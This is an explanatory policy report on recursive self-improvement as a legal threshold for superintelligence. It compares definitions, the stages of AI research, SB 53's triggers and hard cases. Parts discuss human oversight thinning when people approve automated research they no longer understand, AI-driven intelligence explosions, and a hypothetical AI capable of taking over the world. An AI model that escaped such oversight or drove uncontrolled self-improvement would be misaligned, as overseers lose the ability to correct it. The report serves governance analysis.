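# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold for superintelligence: definitions, full automation of AI research, and where the law could draw a line

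## How AI systems are developed, and what a legal threshold does

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help produce better AI systems, which are then better at producing their own successors. Alan Turing touched on the idea in 1951, as did the statistician I. J. Good in 1966. Many people expect or fear that the process would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several bills and public statements from 2025 and 2026 propose to ban, pause or closely supervise either recursive self-improvement or superintelligence.

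Any such rule needs a test for when it applies. A leading candidate is the full automation of AI research, meaning that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as people, so that the work needs no human labour. "AI research" here means AI research and development (AI R&D), which covers all the work of producing a better AI system, from choosing research questions to approving the finished model.

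### Models, compute and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A program sets the weights during a training run by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring how far its output is from the desired one and adjusting the weights slightly. This happens on many chips at once, and the longest runs take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers then usually train the model further to improve particular skills or change its behaviour. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes whatever led to success more likely to recur.

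Compute means computing power. Developers use it to train models, run them for staff and customers, and test research ideas. Lawmakers measure a model's compute in individual arithmetic operations. The numbers are so large that they write them with exponents, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of the time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. California also defines the term in a 2025 statute known as SB 53. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year.

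An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code and opening files. It can work for minutes or hours without waiting for a person, choosing each step based on what it finds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how agents changed the company's work. At first, staff copied snippets of code from a chatbot into their editors. From 2025 they had agents that wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 the agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

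### The seven stages of AI research

There is no official list of the tasks in AI research. The most detailed attempt is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It is modelled on a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and it sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four. A division into seven stages suits legal questions better. It leaves out communication, which goes on throughout, and separates out the decisions to train a large model and to put it into use, because a company commits itself at those points.

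An invented example helps. Suppose a team wonders whether adding worked mathematical solutions to the training data would make a model better at programming.

1. Choosing questions. Somebody has to decide that this idea deserves time and compute ahead of others. The question may equally concern the cause of some odd behaviour, or how a model will do on a new test. At Anthropic the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on at all.

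2. Designing experiments. The team turns the idea into a comparison. It will train two small models on the same data, except that one also gets the worked solutions, and it fixes beforehand which programming test will settle the matter.

3. Writing code. Engineers write the programs that prepare the data, train the two models and score them. They also build and repair the shared infrastructure on which everyone's experiments depend.

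4. Running experiments. Small experiments may need no more than a command to start. Large ones have to run across many machines, and people watch them for signs of failure, relying on rules of thumb and stepping in as problems appear. At Anthropic a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and the culprit was a single obscure debugging setting.

5. Interpreting results. Say the model with the extra mathematics scores two points higher. The team must judge whether that is chance, and whether the gain would survive in a far larger model. It often does not: in one Anthropic project on AI safety, agents found methods that worked very well in the experiment but did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

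6. Deciding what to train at full scale. Research leaders choose which of the promising ideas go into the next big training run. A poor choice in a small experiment wastes an afternoon or a week, but a poor choice here can tie up expensive chips for months.

7. Approving the model for use. Staff test the model for ability and for danger, and someone with authority decides who may use it and under what safeguards.

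The work seldom moves straight through these stages. Results raise new questions, and many experiments never reach the sixth stage. The stages also depend on each other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes research as a loop in which failure at any one part can hold back the whole, so doing one stage ten times faster does not make the loop ten times faster.

Anthropic, like many in the field, uses a coarser split between engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, which corresponds roughly to stages three and four. Research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next, which corresponds roughly to stages one, two and five. The distinction matters because AI has advanced faster in engineering, and in running well-specified experiments, than in choosing goals.

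Any such list describes how people do the work now. Epoch AI concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research, and that some tasks might become unnecessary. For instance, AI systems with other ways of sharing findings may not need to write memos summarising them.

### Use inside the company

A model is often approved more than once, because a developer can use it for months before selling it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes this internal deployment as a provider making a model or system available for use inside its own organization. It may be temporary or permanent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly. Internal use can even begin before training has finished. For example, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training.

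In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced future AI systems internally first, including for high-value work such as automating AI research. A model could therefore help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that rules for AI borrow from product law, where obligations begin when a product reaches the market. This is awkward for regulators when a developer uses a model internally. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use does not count as deployed. The statute covers internal use in separate provisions, which require, among other things, that large frontier developers send the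 state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

### Better software and better chips

AI progress comes from hardware and software, which improve at different speeds. Hardware progress means better chips, or more of them. Software progress covers nearly everything else, including better data, algorithms and code, more efficient ways to train and run models, and better management of the research itself. The two can substitute for each other up to a point. A new method that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability helps a developer reach that level about as much as doubling its stock of chips would.

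Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on further AI research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically has to wait for years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. Because of this difference in delay, they focus on the case in which software alone drives an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

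Software progress still needs hardware, because stage four uses compute no matter how skilled the researchers are. Long training runs also slow the cycle, though developers can sometimes avoid them by training an existing model further instead of starting from scratch.

A legal threshold based on chips or operations tracks hardware progress directly but captures little software progress. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a model that would once have exceeded a threshold set in operations may now stay below it.

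### What a trigger does

In law, a trigger is the condition that brings a duty or a prohibition into force. In most of the United States, for example, drivers commit an offence at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 per cent, however well they drive. Legislators want to prevent dangerous driving, but they based the rule on blood alcohol because the danger rises with it and police can measure it with a simple test.

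Drafters of AI rules also have to find something measurable that tracks what worries them. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a threshold should be "clear, measurable, and verifiable", and should track whatever risk or benefit the rule is meant to address. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft of California's report on AI policy, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues add that a definition should be hard to circumvent and flexible enough to change.

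Triggers for AI come in four kinds:

- An input trigger depends on what went into a system: under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
- A capability trigger depends on what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way.
- An activity trigger depends on what a developer does, such as starting a training run, releasing a model or letting agents conduct research without supervision.
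- An outcome trigger depends on something that has already happened in the world, such as an injury, a theft of weights or a measured jump in the pace of AI progress.

The European figure comes from *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which presents it alongside the capability thresholds in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

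One statute can use all four kinds of threshold, as SB 53 does. It uses an input, 10^26 operations, to determine which models and developers it covers. Large frontier developers must define their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess their models against them. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, which is an activity, it must publish a transparency report. It must report a critical safety incident, which is an outcome, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

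SB 53 combines a threshold for a model's training compute with a revenue test for large developers. The revenue test is somewhat at odds with the advice the state had received in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group warned that thresholds based on developer characteristics such as headcount might miss important companies, and suggested that training compute might be the most attractive basis.

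SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

In a bill, "full automation of AI research" could mean a trigger under more than one of the four headings, and each kind of trigger calls for different evidence. If the statute applies once AI systems *can* do all seven stages, the trigger is a capability, and the regulator needs tests of ability. If it applies once a company *lets* them do all seven, the trigger is an activity, and the regulator needs to see how the company works. If it applies only once research has visibly accelerated, the trigger is an outcome.

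### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently this was a theoretical matter, but in 2026 developers began to report that AI was doing much of their research. Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged. It also said they were leading 26 per cent of its model research and development under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, though people there still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Legislators have also proposed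 limits. Anthropic has said that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

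## Superintelligence: the competing definitions

Most of the proposed limits aim to prevent superintelligence, so the most direct trigger would be superintelligence itself. A court or regulator would then have to know what the word covers. Definitions differ on four points: whom the AI has to outperform (the comparison class), at which tasks, by what margin, and whether the definition describes an ability or an effect on the world.

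### Sixty years of definitions

The oldest definition still in regular use comes from I. J. Good, whose essay scholars date to 1965 or 1966. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine would have to beat the cleverest individual at each activity, such as the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiating. Designing machines is also an intellectual activity, which mattered for Good's argument that an intelligence explosion would follow.

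The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to popularise the word "superintelligence". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used it for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they can do things no individual can, but are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

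Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reworded this definition to require an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes this wording and the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

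A participant in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group on the book, noticed that the definition of collective superintelligence compares a group with the best groups of the day, while the general definition compares an intellect with humans. Companies and scientific fields have been improving for a long time, so the threshold for a collective keeps rising. The participant doubted that a concept would be very useful in an argument if its threshold varied by kind of entity and changed over time. Such a concept would cause at least as much trouble in a statute.

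The best-known campaign definition comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call released on October 22, 2025, by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Hundreds of scientists and public figures had signed it, according to one signatory's account in Asia Times. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The definition appears only in a context note below the call, which says AI companies want to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person taken separately or everyone working together, which would be a much higher bar.

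Legal scholars have not settled on one meaning either. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, defines superintelligence as AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". This is a low bar, because it does not specify which humans the agents must outperform or by how much. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a LawAI review of 101 definitions, lists very similar wording under artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means AI at about the human level. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a draft chapter on legal personality, refers to entities "surpassing human cognition in every domain", which is about as high a bar as a definition can set.

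| Definition | Whom it must beat | At which tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, general definition | "Humans", unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, collective form | Any current cognitive system | Many very general domains | "Vastly" |
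| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "All humans", singly or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
| Kolt | "Humans", unspecified | Cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, "generally" | None stated |

All of these definitions describe ability, so a law that adopted any of them would have a capability trigger. The LawAI review lists one mixed definition, which also requires the system to be capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances on much shorter timescales than today's, but that requirement is still a test of capability.

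Company leaders use their own comparison classes. Suleyman (2025), writing for Microsoft AI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as far exceeding human performance at all tasks. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, prefers the term "powerful AI" and compares it with top experts field by field, describing a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant ones.

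Google DeepMind's definition is the most demanding and the most specific. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. It compares such a system with tens of thousands of imagined experts, well coordinated and working for ten years on a single problem. The superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools would make them more capable, and in the extreme case they could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. A statute that compared AI with "humans" would have a milder version of this problem, since people in 2030 will have that year's AI to help them.

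### What a legal definition needs

The LawAI review takes six requirements for legal definitions from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A definition should not be overinclusive (covering things the law is not aimed at) or underinclusive (missing things the law is aimed at). It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others have proposed a seventh requirement, "ex ante clarity", which means people should be able to tell whether a model will meet the definition, ideally before anyone deploys or even develops it.

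These requirements are in tension. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. The threshold was precise, but chips improved so quickly that officials had to change it six times within a decade. Definitions in words can also fail. The Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

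Borrowing a technical term is also difficult because courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts' meaning. "Superintelligence" is a risky word for this reason, partly because a US executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

The definitions in the table do well on two of the requirements: lay readers can understand them, and new techniques would not make them obsolete, because they mention no chips or training methods. They do badly on precision, because "far", "greatly" and "significantly" don't specify an amount. Vague terms can still be useful in politics. The LawAI review points out that disputes about what counts as "the environment" have not made environmental policy meaningless, and that words such as superintelligence let the public debate a goal that AI companies openly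 profess. A prohibition needs more precise wording, and concrete cases are the best way to find out what each definition covers and misses.

### A chess engine and a theorem prover

Good, Bostrom, the October statement and Kolt all rightly exclude chess engines, which beat every human at one task but can do nothing else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such systems "savants", and counts pocket calculators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins among them. The range of tasks is therefore important in a legal definition, since a law covering any system that "exceeds human performance at any cognitive task" would also cover calculators.

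Stockfish, a chess engine that can crush any human player, misjudges some positions that beginners understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the example of fortresses, defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break down. It predicts that an AI could have a similar gap, and that one which dominated humans at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, would still be "pretty capable of taking over the world". Good's definition, read literally, would exclude that AI because it requires superiority at *all* intellectual activities. Later definitions avoid this by using the words "virtually" and "essentially", but they don't specify how large a gap is allowed.

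The leading models of 2026 have gaps much larger than a set of puzzles. AI systems have constructed a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have also found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Yet they remain poor judges of open-ended research, where nobody has stated the problem and no proof checker can confirm the answer. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* earlier described its systems as able to outperform the smartest humans in some intellectual competitions but still "spikey", with serious weaknesses.

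Such a model is not a superintelligence in the sense of far exceeding the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Good's definition easily excludes it, and the October statement probably does too, since judging research involves many cognitive tasks. Under Bostrom's general definition, the answer depends on how domains are counted. A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* shows a hypothetical superintelligence exceeding human performance in 17 of 20 domains. If "research judgement" is one domain among twenty, a model could fail it completely and still qualify, but the same model looks much further from qualifying if the list has separate entries for choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results.

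Kolt's wording is the most likely to wrongly include the theorem prover. Most people cannot prove a new theorem or find a flaw in an operating system, so a regulator could argue that the model already "generally" outperforms humans. The developer would reply that the comparison should be with experts. Kolt did not need to settle this in an article abstract, but a court would have to choose. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects to the phrase "human-level AI" on similar grounds, because it matters which humans and which capabilities one has in mind.

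None of these definitions accounts for cost. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes a test on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent, against about 64 per cent for the average paid online worker. The model generated text as long as 5,700 copies of *War and Peace* to reach that score, at a cost above most people's annual salaries. Whether this counts as outperforming humans depends on whether the legal standard is the best result a system can reach at any price or the best it can reach at an affordable one. There is reason to use the first standard in a ban meant to prevent catastrophe, since a government or a large company might well pay for a single dangerous result.

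### A thousand copies, and a model one step short

Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies of a system that works about as well as a competent professional, and the copies share notes and divide up tasks. No single copy is superintelligent under any of the definitions. The group could qualify, depending on whether a lawyer treats it as one "machine" or "intellect" and on whom it has to outperform.

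The group would outperform any one person at many tasks, but not all. A thousand professionals can build a large piece of software or audit a bank, which an individual could not do in a reasonable time. But *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, where ten people working in parallel are only a little faster than one. A thousand competent mathematicians also do not necessarily add up to one great mathematician. Good's definition, which says "all", therefore excludes the group. The October statement might include it if "all humans" means each human separately, but a large company would then already be superintelligent. If the phrase means all of humanity together, a thousand copies fall far short. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes the same distinction, arguing that an AI combining all existing machine abilities would on average outperform any person, but perhaps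 not humanity seen as a single agent. Kolt's definition refers to "AI agents" in the plural and does not say whether to count them together.

Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence gives the most sensible answer. It requires the group to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system, and a thousand human-level workers amount to a medium-sized company. His 1998 reason for excluding companies applies less clearly to the copies, because any one of them could hold a conversation while drawing on the others' notes.

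Genewein and colleagues accept that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. If the "tens of thousands" of experts in their benchmark means 20,000, those experts put in 200,000 years of work over ten years, and the AI has to do better in about one year. In that time, a thousand copies at human speed would supply 1,000 years of work, or one two-hundredth as much. At fifty times human speed, they would supply a quarter. Hours of work are a crude measure of ability, but the calculation shows that the same weights could be far below the benchmark or close to it depending on how many chips the developer rents, and a regulator who tested one copy would see no difference.

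The last case is a model that falls short on the day of the test but would qualify after a week of cheap extra training or a connection to better software tools. The definitions all describe what a system can do as it stands, so on a natural reading they exclude this model. The LawAI review notes a similar problem with definitions of "frontier" models: a model may show no hazardous abilities when its developer first evaluates it, but others may later reuse or recombine it in ways that cause serious harm. A developer could also exploit the gap by finishing everything except the last step, much as the Soviet designers kept their system just short of being "in orbit".

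A judge might read "can" broadly enough to include abilities that a model would gain with a little more work. That reading has no natural limit, because nearly any model could become a very different one with enough further training. To include such abilities without covering nearly every model, a drafter would have to state how much time, money and compute the modification may take.

### Why confirmation may come too late

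Even a tidier version of these definitions would be hard to apply, because "exceeds humans at nearly everything" covers an open-ended list of tasks, which testers can only sample. A model that passes a thousand tests may fail at something nobody thought to include, and tests designed for people, such as the bar examination, may not measure the same thing in a machine. If a definition requires superiority at all tasks, a developer can rebut the claim that its model is superintelligent by finding one task at which the model is worse than a person, whereas a regulator would have to show superiority at every task. Some comparisons are also impossible to run, such as testing a model against 20,000 experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010.

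Mathematics offers a cleaner definition of general intelligence, but no help with the threshold. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score, which is the weighted sum of an agent's performance across all computable tasks:

score(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(task)) × performance(agent, task)

Here K(task) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks receive more weight. No procedure can calculate K for every task, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. The score is also continuous, with no threshold for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use the score only to ground their informal terms.

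Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that it is impossible in general to establish what a system is capable of from a description of its program, before anyone runs it. They relied on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disagrees, finding that the theorem does not in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as intelligence. Deciding the question may therefore be possible, but this finding does not provide a method. Regulators have an easier problem in one respect, since they would be dealing with one particular model instead of every possible machine, but no one has a proof technique that would work on a model of the size companies now train.

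These difficulties matter most for a prohibition on development, which is what the October statement calls for. A developer planning a training run can calculate roughly how many operations it will use, but not whether the finished model will exceed humans at nearly everything. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used in training, have predicted results well over limited ranges, but Genewein and colleagues note that simple versions sometimes break down. They also predict scores on particular measures, which are much narrower than superiority across all cognitive work. The developer would have to build and test the model to learn whether it had broken the law, and by then its staff might already be using the model to build the next one.

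## Recursive self-improvement: what counts and what does not

Confirming that a system is superintelligent may take too long, so some proposals target recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process that might produce it. A regulator could in principle observe RSI while it was under way inside a company. But definitions of RSI vary so much that it began years ago under the loosest and has not yet begun under the strictest.

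### From a self-rewriting program to a company

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion already included recursive self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes two similar passages from 1966. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected rapid evolution once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested that when machines build other machines, the process degenerates below a critical size, but above it each generation can be more complex than the last.

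The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the concept in 2001 and 2007 under the name "seed AI". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the definition as requiring that a seed AI's changes to itself expand its capacity to improve, as well as its performance at some task. People usually pictured one program editing its own code. According to Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, such a program would need a model of itself, access to source code that it can understand and rewrite, and a conclusion that its goals call for self-improvement.

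The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a rigorous version in 2003, the Gödel machine. This program contains a full description of itself and rewrites its own code when its search finds a mathematical proof that the change would serve its goals better than carrying on unchanged. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, which makes the design recursive. Genewein and colleagues point out that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, under which some true statements have no proof. The machine might therefore never be able to justify a useful rewrite. Such searches are also far too slow to run in practice. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working RSI software.

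Today's models improve by another route, in which a model can write training code, produce data and run experiments for the next one. They improve this way because nobody, including the model, can read through billions of weights and pick better ones by hand. Anthropic therefore used the term "recursive self-improvement" in a June 2026 report to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The phrase "erupted on social media" after that report, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and start-ups such as Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence now work on it.

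### Three conditions

The definitions in use combine three conditions:

- **Contribution:** AI helps to produce its successor.
- **Compounding:** the successor is better at helping to produce the one after it.
- **Autonomy:** the loop runs without people.

Some definitions require an AI system to do little more than contribute to its own modification. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts as recursive self-improvement any process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised system from then on, including for further improvement. The definition does not require the revised system to be better at making improvements.

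Compounding is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, and Yampolskiy describes it as a system that "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory would not qualify under Yampolskiy's definition, but engineering a faster kind of memory would. The practical test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it makes the next improvement. Most existing systems fail this test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 of these systems and found that the procedure for making improvements was almost always a fixed program that did not change as the system got better.

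*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point, using h for the system's way of acting, B for the assumptions that guide its learning, and U for the rule that revises those assumptions. In conventional machine learning, training changes h while a human designer chooses B. In RSI, the system uses U to change B and can also change U, which affects every later round.

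A taxonomy described in *CARE* (2026) separates systems by their degree of autonomy: those in which people review each update, those that update themselves while people keep oversight and control of deployment, and those that operate with no human intervention. *CARE* uses the term recursive self-improvement in its title for customer-service software agents that find their own errors and retrain automatically, even though a new version has to pass evaluation before it reaches customers.

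It is also hard to say when people have left the loop. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead, and soon found that it had to settle what the term meant. Would it be RSI if people still supplied the hardware or approved each step, but AI did everything else? Conitzer worries that the people approving might stop understanding what they approve, and compares them with a judge who sees only that a computer has labelled a defendant "high-risk". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) goes further and calls approval without comprehension meaningless. On this view, a company could satisfy a rule that required a human signature even if its loop effectively ran without people.

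### Whether RSI has begun

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026). He called this dynamic recursive self-improvement (RSI) and said it was "starting to happen" across the industry. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written of RSI in its own report, "We are not there yet."

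Events over the summer may account for some of the change, but the two statements also apply different conditions. Amodei's requires that AI contribute to AI development and speed it up as a result. The June report also requires that AI work autonomously, and people at the company were still choosing goals and judging results when Amodei wrote. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits to prevent "full" RSI, where "full" seems to mark this difference.

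Others also disagree about whether RSI is already happening. Conitzer asks whether it is RSI if people are still needed for some steps but AI greatly accelerates the whole process, and says this "already seems true today". Bodkin and colleagues treat full automation as what makes RSI possible, which puts it in the future, though they quote Amodei's September statement in the same discussion. The mathematician Olle Häggström also places RSI in the future in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He criticises Anthropic's plan by estimating what would happen "once RSI takes off", which adds a requirement about speed.

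These people could agree on every fact about what happens inside Anthropic and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. That would be a serious problem in court if a statute banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it. A prosecutor could quote Amodei's September essay to argue that RSI had begun, and the defence could quote Anthropic's June report to argue that it had not.

### What the "self" is

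The meaning of "self" is a separate dispute. Yampolskiy noticed that a program that kept rewriting itself would soon have replaced most of its original code, and asked what "self" would then refer to. One answer was that such a system is trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. Genewein and colleagues likewise use "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, and "auto-improvement" would do as well.

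They describe three ways this can happen. AI can produce better code and designs for its successors, including better chip designs. It can produce data, such as proofs, software tools or worked solutions, that later models learn from or look up. Many AI agents can also specialise and divide up work, then reinvest the resources they save. None of these requires a model to alter its own weights.

Eryk Salvaggio thinks the question of what counts as the "self" exposes a weakness in the idea of recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adopts the view that every improvement loop replaces some human judgement with an automatic signal. What a system can do then depends on where one draws its boundary and whether anything inside that boundary can supply a good enough signal. Such a signal is easy to supply for code and mathematics, because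 a program can check the answer, and developers have trained models heavily on these tasks. Salvaggio doubts that skill at them carries over to the rest of research. Many copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker.

There is good evidence for part of this. *MetaRSI / RSI2* found that 69 per cent of the systems it surveyed measured their improvement against a target that a machine could check, such as a suite of software tests. Salvaggio also cites an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' attempts. The agents coped with the engineering, but did not incorporate feedback well or recognise when an approach had failed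 and they should start again.

This evidence counts against autonomy more than against compounding. If the boundary includes the whole company, its staff can supply the judgement and variety that the models lack, and each new model can still speed up their work. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On that account, progress would continue to compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because people would spend their time on the small share of the work that needs it. Salvaggio's objection is strongest if progress depends on rare new ideas, and Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's methods can produce an AI that has such ideas.

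Yampolskiy would have resisted counting the company as the "self". In 2015 he called this "indirect" improvement, because the scientists' tools had improved but the scientists had not. That distinction is hard to defend in a law, since a model is equally dangerous whether or not its designers have changed. A narrow reading of "self" would also be easy to exploit. Bodkin and colleagues recount that in 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, called for no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. A developer could reply that its model had trained a separate model rather than improved itself.

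### Hard cases

| Case | Contribution | Compounding | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | For a round or two | Yes, once started |
| Chip-design software | Yes, indirectly | Slowly | No |
| AlphaZero, trained on its own games | Yes | Yes, within a game | Yes, once started |
| Conitzer's small language model | In form only | No | Nearly |
| AlphaEvolve at Google | Yes | Slight | No |
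| A coding agent in a laboratory | Yes | Yes, mainly in engineering | No |

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler also makes programs run faster. Yampolskiy suggests that if an optimising compiler processed its own source code, the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and that after a few more, further passes would bring no gain. The compiler needs no human help once started, so autonomy by itself is a poor guide to danger.

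For decades, chip-design software has helped engineers design the chips that later versions of the software run on. A law that required only that a system contribute to its own improvement would cover this software, along with much of the computer industry. The software benefits from faster chips, but each cycle includes manufacturing, and people decide what to build.

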